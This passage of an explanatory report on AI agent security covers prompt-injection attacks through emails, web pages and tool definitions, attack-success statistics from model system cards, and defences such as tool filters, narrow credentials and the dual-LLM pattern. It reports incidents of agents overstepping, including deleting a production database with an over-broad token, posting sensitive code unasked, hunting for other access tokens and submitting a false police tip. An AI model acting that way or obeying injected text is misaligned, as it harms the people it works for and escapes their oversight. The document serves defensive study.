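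None of these studies reports how the success rate changes with the number of connected tools. Wang and colleagues added one hostile definition to each server's existing tools, and Li and colleagues attacked one genuine tool at a time. A longer list might bury a hostile definition among harmless ones, or it might give the attacker more powerful tools to misuse. More tools plausibly create more opportunities for attack, but nobody yet knows whether the danger rises in proportion to their number.

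A hostile tool definition would be in the invoice agent's context for all 300 calls, including the 60 that make entries in the accounts, whereas a supplier's email has no influence until the agent reads it. Clearing the context after each invoice wouldn't help, because the harness reloads the definitions each time. With five tools and 60 entries, there are 300 combinations of a definition and an entry. If the company connected 15 more tools for occasional use, there would be 1,200, even in a month when the agent called none of the new ones.

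## What the agent may do without asking

The permissions that limit the damage from a hostile email or tool definition also limit the damage when there is no attack and the agent misjudges what its user wants.

The online shop's checkout can do less than its credentials allow. A programmer put a check in front of each operation so that, for example, customers can see only their own orders. The checkout's key for the payment company may also permit refunds, but the checkout never issues one because nobody wrote code for it.

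An agent has no such second limit. It can use everything its tools and keys allow, in any order. The invoice agent's five tools give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five calls, before counting different arguments. The company wants only six of these, the ones with the email first, the three lookups next in any order, and the entry last. Unless somebody builds a check into the harness, only the model's judgement rules out the other 3,119.

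Companies' credential management systems don't suit AI agents well. According to the Frontier Model Forum, standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets one program act in another on a user's behalf, are designed for applications that behave predictably and act for a single person or machine.

Access can also outlast the reason for granting it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, puts 44 of its 695 cases in a category where authority granted for one purpose spread to others. In one, Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from GitHub projects after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Keys and internal software from more than 20,000 projects could still be retrieved.

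### The confused deputy

Programs with more rights than the people who use them caused trouble long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer, who had no right to change the billing file, named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

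Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output to the named file was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and banning the whole directory might block legitimate requests. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular write. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

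The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler, because a supplier without access to the company's accounts can email an agent that has it. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who use an agent to reach tools they couldn't otherwise use. The agent is also easier to mislead than the compiler, because Hardy's customer could supply only a file name, while a supplier can write a whole request in any words and the model may follow it.

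Hardy's remedy is a capability, which both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. A customer with no right to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it. A company could similarly limit an agent to one supplier's account for each invoice, though the agent could still misuse that account.

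### When every call is allowed

An ordinary permission check compares the caller, the operation and the record with a set of rules. It has no information about why the agent is making the call. Suppose the invoice agent receives a new invoice with the same number as one from last month. It reads the old entry, decides it was a mistake, deletes it and books the new one. If the accounts tool lets the agent read, delete and write entries, every call passes the check. An accountant would have asked first, because the company may already have paid the old invoice.

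The missing limit is in what the user asked for, and it is hard to turn into rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, point out that conventional permissions draw a precise line between what a program may and may not do, while a user's instructions to an agent are ambiguous and depend on context. They tested whether agents stay within those instructions. Each of their 286 tasks has a contract

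𝒜 = (*I*, *C*, *O*),

where *I* is the user's instruction, *C* lists what counts as completing the task, and *O* lists actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. The tasks derive from 44 documented cases. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts a reply from the user's account, including sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix. The test environment deliberately left such actions possible, since being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it.

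Agents took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models and three harnesses. The rate was almost the same among runs that completed the task (19.1%), so completing a task is no evidence that the agent stayed within its instructions. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, reasoning setting and harness, but setting the models to reason more made no overall difference.

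Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious injection and 23.5% of runs with everyday work pressure. Even a perfect defense against outsiders would not prevent the overstepping that occurs under everyday pressure.

Every task contained a temptation to overstep, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. The figure could be too low for these tasks, since it covers only the actions listed beforehand. The runs had a five-minute limit, so they don't show whether agents drift further from their instructions over hundreds of calls.

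An agent can overstep just by reading data. In one scenario from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of people supervising an agent, the agent reads the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The bank's log would record a permitted request from a valid account.

### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

Simon Willison first described the best-known dangerous combination of permissions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (16 June 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

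An agent that can access private data, read text from outsiders and send information out can be used to steal that data. A stranger can put an instruction in text the agent reads, and the agent can then fetch the data and send it to them. Each of these steps may also be part of the agent's normal work. The theft requires all three abilities, because without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without text from outsiders a stranger can't influence the agent, and without a way to send information out the data stays where it is.

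Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which combined all three properties. Anyone could post a problem report on a public project, the agent could read private projects, and it could propose code changes where the attacker would see them. People can also create this combination by accident when they connect tools from several companies, none of which controls what the others' tools can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three properties at once.

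The way to send data out is the easiest part to overlook. The invoice agent has no email tool, but it requests web pages, and Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can also send information out, since the request goes to somebody else's server. The invoice agent therefore has all three parts, which are the company's private orders and accounts, 120 outsider texts per run, and web requests.

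Willison's list covers data theft. To plant a false entry, an outsider needs only to get text read by an agent that can write to the accounts. Removing the invoice agent's web access would make it harder to steal the company's order prices, but a supplier's email could still influence every entry the agent makes after reading it.

### Unrequested actions with no attacker

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses to manage their bookings and customers. Techzine, relaying the account of the founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it on its own. It used an access token that was meant for a limited function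 but in practice gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call deleted the database and its backups, and that the whole episode took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

Nobody had tricked the agent into deleting the database. Railway received a valid token and a permitted command. Most of what the public knows comes from Crane, who had reason to blame the tools. But his account also shows that a conventional control was missing, because a token actually limited to its function could not have deleted the database.

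A second case involved no credentials. In July 2026, according to the Philadelphia police, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a public tip website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Anthropic said the model was running a test that involved interacting with randomly selected websites. Anyone may fill in the form, so no permission check on the police's side would have refused the tip. Only a limit on which sites the agent could contact, or on what it could submit to them, would have prevented it.

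Telling an agent to stop may not limit what it does either. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, wiped a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any changes. Whatever form the freeze took, it did not remove the agent's ability to make changes.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents taking actions their users would not have approved. Its post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The post distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what an action will affect.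 Overeager actions are hard to detect because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

### How much autonomy agents have in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest public measurement of what agents do unsupervised. It uses data from 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, and separate records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

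In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

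The Claude Code records support the second explanation. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops. Experienced users had apparently switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it worked.

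A Claude model made the API classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the data by hand. When they checked the method on other records, the model was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figures of 73%, 87% and 67% are therefore upper bounds. The model also couldn't detect safeguards elsewhere in a customer's system or reliably distinguish real transactions from tests. The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic changed Claude Code's default settings in August.

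The study's most serious limitation for judging exposure is that it examined calls one at a time. A web request that sends a confidential price to an outsider can't be undone, but viewed in isolation it appears to be a lookup.

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a run of 300 calls has 300 × 0.008 = 2.4 irreversible calls on average. If they occurred independently, 91% of runs would have at least one. They probably cluster, though, as errors do. If one run in 25 had 60 irreversible calls and the rest had none, the average would still be 2.4, but only 4% of runs would have any.

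The average also depends on the mix of work in the sample. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Agents that make many calls per task also count for more in the sample. For the invoice agent, the number of irreversible actions depends on what happens after each entry. If an employee releases payments a week later, the company can correct all 60 entries, and the agent takes no irreversible actions. If each entry triggers an immediate payment, the agent takes 60 irreversible actions, or 25 times the average, with the same five tools and 300 calls.

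### Approving each call or watching the run

A person who approves each call can stop an action before it happens, which is the only time stopping an irreversible action helps. Nobody watching PocketOS's agent could have been expected to intervene within nine seconds. User complaints also suggest that agents don't ask often enough by themselves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users reported, counts 276 reports of agents that took consequential steps without asking and 81 of agents that asked needlessly. People may be more inclined to report a deleted file than an annoying question.

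In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning setting and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking was the cause. The tests also used a simulated user that refused every unauthorized proposal, and real people are much less strict.

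Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

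These testers had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects, so the experiment may exaggerate their carelessness. But according to the same report, real users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses permission checks, which removes the prompts altogether.

In its February study, Anthropic argued that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they are paying attention but doesn't show that they stop harmful actions in time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

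Anthropic has since handed most approvals to a second model, which checks actions before they happen and blocks the risky ones. In the experiment, this check would have blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, though Willison points out that 11% still get through. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943. Earlier figures from Anthropic, which sells the product, are less favourable. On 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the check missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The Anthropic engineers who built it write that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

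People are more likely to review carefully when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

If the company asked an employee to approve all 300 of the invoice agent's calls, 250 of the requests would come after the first 50, when the testers caught about one dangerous command in 20. If it asked only about the 60 entries in the accounts, ten requests would come after the first 50. But the employee would then have no chance to stop a web request that leaks an order price, because none of the 60 entries sends anything outside the company.

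## What attack tests and public incidents show

Testers check how an agent responds to an attack by giving it an ordinary task, exposing it to hostile text or a hostile tool, and observing what it does. Developers now publish attack success rates when they release a model. These rates vary widely with the setup. In one 2026 release, attacks on the same model succeeded 0% of the time in one setting and 78.6% in another.

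Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, helped shape later attack tests. Both planted hostile instructions in simulated tool responses, and AgentDojo also scored whether the agent completed its user's task. Their original results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models tested.

### What a published rate counts

Testers define success in different ways. Suppose a hostile email leads the invoice agent to try to change a supplier's bank details, and the accounts system rejects the change. The model failed, but the company lost nothing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would count a violation if data reached an outside destination, and would score a partly successful attack against the agent. Li and colleagues, whose defence, *PACE*, checks each call just before it runs, count an attack as successful if it causes an irreversible action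 nobody requested or obtains a secret. That definition excludes a false entry that an accountant could still reverse, even though the company would want to know about it.

The unit used to count successful attacks matters as much as the definition of success. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported successes as a percentage of all attacks. In a test with ten environments, ten successes in 1,000 attempts would be a 1% rate, but the attacker could have defeated anywhere from one environment to all ten.

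A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare, but a developer can train against it. GPT-5-Mini got a perfect score on one such set, yet people who could adapt their attacks still succeeded against it. Automated attackers adapt only to a degree. Anthropic's automated attacker tries and combines techniques already known to work, so a person who invents a new one might do better.

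An attack success rate should also be reported with a measure of useful work, because an agent that refuses every task has a rate of zero. Li and colleagues report both for their defence. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied in 14, and it reduced the work agents completed by at most three percentage points. In a small adaptive test, the attacker reached none of 30 targets. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because an attacker with a true success rate of 9.5% would still fail on all 30 about one time in 20.

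Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the system under test should never grade itself. They also want testers to look for effects such as changed files and network traffic, and people to recheck 10% to 20% of the automatic labels. As example values, they suggest running 100 trials for each type of attack and blocking a new version if its rate of unsafe behaviour rises by more than two percentage points.

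If the true rate is 5%, the difference between two tests of 100 trials typically varies by about three points through chance alone, so the rule would often block a harmless update or pass a harmful one. The same recommendations include calculating how many trials a comparison needs, which would show that 100 is too few.

### From one attempt to two hundred

If attack attempts are independent, the formula for uncorrected errors also gives the chance that at least one succeeds. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and an 87% chance within 200.

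Measured attack success rates also climb with repetition, but less steeply. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the developer's tests of the model. The agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%.

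If attempts were independent, ten would have been enough to reach a success rate of 86%, and 200 would have made success practically certain. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which independent attempts would produce if each had only a 0.77% chance of success. Attempts on the same scenario therefore seem to succeed or fail together. In some scenarios the attack probably succeeded almost at once, while in about a fifth all 200 attempts failed.

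The percentages at 200 attempts also exactly match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards prevented a successful attack in three of them, which is too few to estimate their effect precisely.

For OpenAI's human testers, who attacked the trained GPT-5-Mini, the formula predicts success in about 19% of tasks, compared with the actual 11.7%.

The success rate for a single attempt therefore understates the danger from a persistent attacker, and the formula can overstate it. When a developer publishes success rates for different numbers of attempts, an operator should use those instead of extrapolating. The operator also has to decide how many attempts are realistic. For the invoice agent, each email is an attempt. Two hundred extra emails in a month might stand out in a mailbox that normally receives 60 invoices, but spread over a year they would add only about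 17 a month.

### Two measures for a whole agent

Attack success rates usually describe a model in someone else's test environment, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measures that operators could apply to their own agents. They report no results for these measures, so operators have no published values to compare against.

The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks the operator's policy at least once:

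UAR = (number of scenarios with a violation) / (number of scenarios).

A companion measure, the policy adherence rate, is the share of all actions that comply with the policy. When runs are long, an operator who sees only this rate may think the agent is nearly perfect even if many runs include a forbidden action. Suppose the company tests the invoice agent in 100 runs of 300 calls, and the agent makes one forbidden call in each of 20 runs. The unsafe action rate is 20%, but the policy adherence rate is 29,980 out of 30,000, or 99.93%.

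The other measure is the privilege-escalation distance, the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. For the invoice agent, this distance is 2, from a supplier's email to the model and then to the accounts. Requiring approval for each entry raises it to 3.

The agent's distance falls from 3 back to 2 if web requests count as privileged actions, as they should when a request can carry an order price out of the company. The path from the email through the model to a web request has a length of 2, whether or not the accounts require approval. The measure uses the shortest path, so the distance stays at 2 until somebody puts a barrier in front of web requests too.

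The measure helps find such gaps, but it gives the same distance for an approval step that catches nearly everything as for one that an employee clicks through without reading.

### Results for current models

Most of the detailed figures available here concern Anthropic's models. The next table gives the main ones from 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder, and Digital Applied (2026), which summarized the June system card.

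| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
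| Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Rows from different tests can't be compared. Opus 4.6 has a lower attack success rate in coding than the later Opus 4.8, but that may well reflect a weaker attacker or easier scenarios. Comparisons within the benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan are more meaningful, and there the attack success rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

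The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% attack success rate depends on what was counted. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very resistant. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker who made all 200 would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 is easier to interpret because it already allows for 15 attempts. After 200 attempts, it could still be 2.0% if the attacker can never succeed in the remaining scenarios. If attempts are independent, it would rise to about 24%, and an attacker who learned from each failure could push it higher.

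According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also had a 0% attack success rate as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The sample isn't random, because testers can include only the attacks they can think of. The result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's acknowledgment in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

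Anthropic has since released several newer models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect injection. If the benchmark and the number of attempts stayed the same, Mythos 5.1's attack success rate must be below Opus 5's 2.0%.

The card also reports that, in an automated audit of its behaviour, Mythos 5.1 accepted authorization claims it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An injection test might not capture this weakness. It could matter for an invoice agent, which constantly reads messages from people who say that somebody has approved something, although the audit wasn't about emails from strangers.

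Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" without including this warning. Anthropic announced newer models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September cards no longer describe the company's latest models.

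System cards also report a separate measure, how often a model refuses malicious requests from its own user. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists both kinds of test under agentic safety. In coding and computer-use tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. That result matters more to a company worried about employees misusing an agent than to one whose agent only reads suppliers' emails.

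These claims have received little outside scrutiny. Gray Swan's benchmark comes from another company, but Anthropic publishes the scores. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* independently reviews the June card but runs no new tests. It concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic gives this regression little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the pattern common to the leading developers.

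In its summary of that card, Anthropic emphasizes that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. It also says that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. Both accounts can be right, because a model can improve on one predecessor and fall behind another. A buyer should therefore check the results for the setting where the agent will work and compare them with those of the model it would replace.

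### How far the tests cover long runs

The 200 attempts in these tests are repeated tries at an attack, each of which may end after a few steps, rather than 200 calls in one run. Ling and colleagues found in their review that existing benchmarks underrepresent risks that develop over long tasks, risks that depend on what the agent has stored, and risks that depend on how an operator deploys it. An invoice agent that makes 300 calls and keeps notes for next month faces all three kinds of risk.

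Good testing practice contributes to the gap. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell testers to reset the agent's state between trials so that one trial can't contaminate the next. This makes results easier to interpret, but it removes the route by which a false note saved in January affects a payment in June. Testing that route requires a sequence of linked sessions, as in the memory benchmarks.

Long runs also increase the work needed to measure rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attacked run in 1,000 goes wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a single failure. At 300 calls per run, that is 900,000 tool calls. A test with 129 clean runs could not rule out a failure rate of 2.3% per run. At that rate, an agent that ran once a month and encountered hostile text every time would have a 24% chance of at least one successful attack in a year.

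Anthropic says it broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but that the testing still has limits. Alignment tests mainly examine what a model does of its own accord, so longer ones may not reveal much about hostile text that enters a run at the tenth call and takes effect at the two-hundredth.

An operator can fill part of the gap by running drills on its own agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest triggering a safe but detectable incident, such as an endless loop, and measuring the "time to contain," which is how long an automatic switch or a person takes to stop it. For a long run, this may be more informative than another percentage. If the invoice agent makes ten entries a minute and the company takes five minutes to stop it, an attack that starts with the first entry can affect 50 of its 60 entries.

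### What researchers have demonstrated

Public reports of attacks on AI agents cover both experiments and crimes, but in July 2026 most were about experiments. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within about ten days.

A researcher at the firm Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, a browser extension through which Anthropic's model reads and operates web pages. Claude for Chrome didn't verify that a request to start one of its nine built-in tasks came from the user, so any other extension the user had installed could start one. Claude had access to the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, so an outsider could potentially have used such an extension to make Claude read them.

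Manifold rated the weakness high severity, and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because the reading then happens silently. The natural fix is to verify where each request comes from, which is ordinary software engineering. The attack didn't depend on manipulating the model with hostile text, so even a model with a perfect score on every injection benchmark would have been vulnerable.

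A second disclosure that month concerned the tool companies use to build agents in ChatGPT. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, an attacker could have used it to create malicious AI workers, starting with a single phishing link. Because the attacker would have misused the authority to create agents, the harm would have depended on what a new agent could access. A company can limit that harm by giving new agents no access to company data until a second person grants it.

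TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (30 August 2026) reports that agents installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. The entry point was documentation that websites publish for AI systems. Researchers found references on 120 domains that pointed to something nobody had claimed, so a criminal could have claimed it and supplied malware. These stale references were a risk because the agents had authority to install software. Website owners can remove the references or claim what they point to, and operators can restrict agents to approved software. The 120 domains are openings for an attack, and the count doesn't show how many criminals have used one.

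### What attackers have done

Criminals have also planted text aimed at AI systems on live websites. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its findings on 3 March 2026. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42's monitoring confirmed active abuse and identified 22 distinct techniques. That count doesn't show how common the attacks are or how often they work.

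The clearest case from Unit 42 is a scam page with hidden instructions for the AI systems that review advertisements. A reviewing system has to read the page, and the scammers tried to use this to get their advertisement approved and harm the people who would then see it. The attack was worthwhile even if the system had no access to money or private data. A platform can reduce the damage by not relying on a single model's verdict, for instance by also checking the advertiser's identity and history.

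Other attackers wanted money directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The entry point was again a web page, and the authority the attackers tried to exploit was the agent's ability to pay. The hidden text shows that somebody tried, but not that any agent paid. An agent that can't make payments, or can pay only recipients the operator has already approved, would be of no use to these attackers.

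In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were developing methods of indirect prompt injection into tools and already advertising them for sale on underground forums. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental but "explicitly not hypothetical". Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the discussions took place on closed forums and that sellers charged by subscription.

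*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the news to a wider audience on 13 August, but it draws on Proofpoint's research, so the July and August accounts count as one piece of evidence. Sellers on criminal forums have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, and Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks. The advertisements are good evidence that criminals expect a market, but they don't reliably show how many agents attackers have compromised.

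These cases have no entry point or victim to examine yet, so there is no specific fix. If the tools work, their main effect will be to make repeated attempts easier. An attacker who might have given up after writing 15 hostile emails by hand could easily send 200 with a subscription. Attack success rates for larger numbers of attempts would then be more realistic.

Attacks through tools, such as postmark-mcp and the malicious skills on ClawHub, have left a clearer record of harm than attacks through text. One reason may be that investigators can still inspect a harmful package after an attack, whereas an agent that obeys a hostile email may leave only a series of permitted calls. The small number of confirmed losses from hostile text is therefore poor evidence that such attacks fail.

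The invoice agent reads 60 web pages in each run, so it could come across a hostile page even if nobody has targeted the company. A request for a cryptocurrency payment would probably achieve nothing, because the agent has no wallet. A supplier's email is more dangerous, because its author knows the reader handles invoices and can tailor the message to that task.

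## Which design choices reduce the exposure, and what they cost

A builder who can't rely on a model to ignore every hostile email can still limit what happens when the model follows the instructions in one. Some of these limits come unchanged from web services. Lotfi and Karim, in *Securing Agentic AI*, list three protections as largely inherited: sandboxing (running a program where it can't touch anything else), narrow credentials and control of outgoing traffic. Pinned versions and spending caps also carry over. Other protections work only by taking decisions away from the model, and these account for most of the ability the agent loses.

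### Fewer tools

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, and leaving a tool out also removes its definition from the context. A builder can choose the tools by hand or use a tool filter, in which the model lists the tools it needs before it reads any outside text and the harness disables the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tried a filter with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and successful injections fell from 152 to 20.

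A filter can't remove a tool that the task requires, so an attacker may still be able to choose an argument that the tool receives. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this "within-tool hijacking". The invoice agent needs its accounts tool, so an attacker could still make it record a false entry.

Filters also fail when the agent can't know at the start which tools it will need. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning, for example because a checkout page turns out to need a login. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. In a later test on AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 75% of tasks without a defence and 9% with a tool filter. A filter should lower the completion rate much less on a repetitive job such as checking invoices, because the builder already knows which tools the job needs.

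### Narrow credentials and fixed definitions

A key that gives access to only one account for one hour limits the damage from theft, attack and misjudgement. Lotfi and Karim list existing standards for tokens that record who delegated a task, that work at only one service, or that only their rightful holder can use. They say the problem is that these protections are optional in protocols for communication between agents.

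A narrow key doesn't prevent misuse within its scope. Short-lived keys take work to set up and can expire during a long run. The harness should renew them, because some agents have searched for other keys after a login error.

David C relays a stricter rule, that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Taken literally, this rule would remove the invoice agent's access to the accounts as soon as it opened a supplier's email. One model could not do the whole job, so the builder would have to separate reading from acting.

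Locking tool definitions is simpler. The harness stores a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) of each approved definition and refuses any definition that no longer matches. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) include such hashes in an inventory of what an agent may do, along with credential scopes and approval rules. They made 33 changes to the inventories of 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or switching off a log, and their comparison program identified the type of every change. This is a modest test because all the changes were in fields the inventory already declared. The inventory also does not block anything by itself.

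Hashes stop a publisher from replacing a definition after approval, but not from supplying a hostile one at the start or changing the server's code. Reviewing changed definitions also takes time. If definitions change as often as the registry entries in Kraishan's census, an agent that stops at every change may often stop for harmless ones.

### Turning outside text into checked fields

The cheapest defence against hostile text is a warning in the prompt. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested this on agents that manage computer networks. Undefended agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attack scenarios, compared with 25.6% after a safety instruction and 18.3% when the prompt marked which text came from outside. Using a second model pass to remove suspicious text brought the rate down to 10%, and the share of useful actions rose from 17% to 85%. These are large gains for little money, but a 10%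 failure rate is still too high for agents that make payments.

A stronger approach keeps outside text away from the model that acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads the outside text, and a privileged model that never sees this text plans and calls tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answers and gives the privileged model only placeholders for them. The privileged model can then request, for example, that a message be sent to an address it hasn't seen.

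The acting model sometimes needs an answer from the raw text to decide what to do next. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets the reading model pass on whole numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also allows labelled summaries, but the acting model still never receives the raw text.

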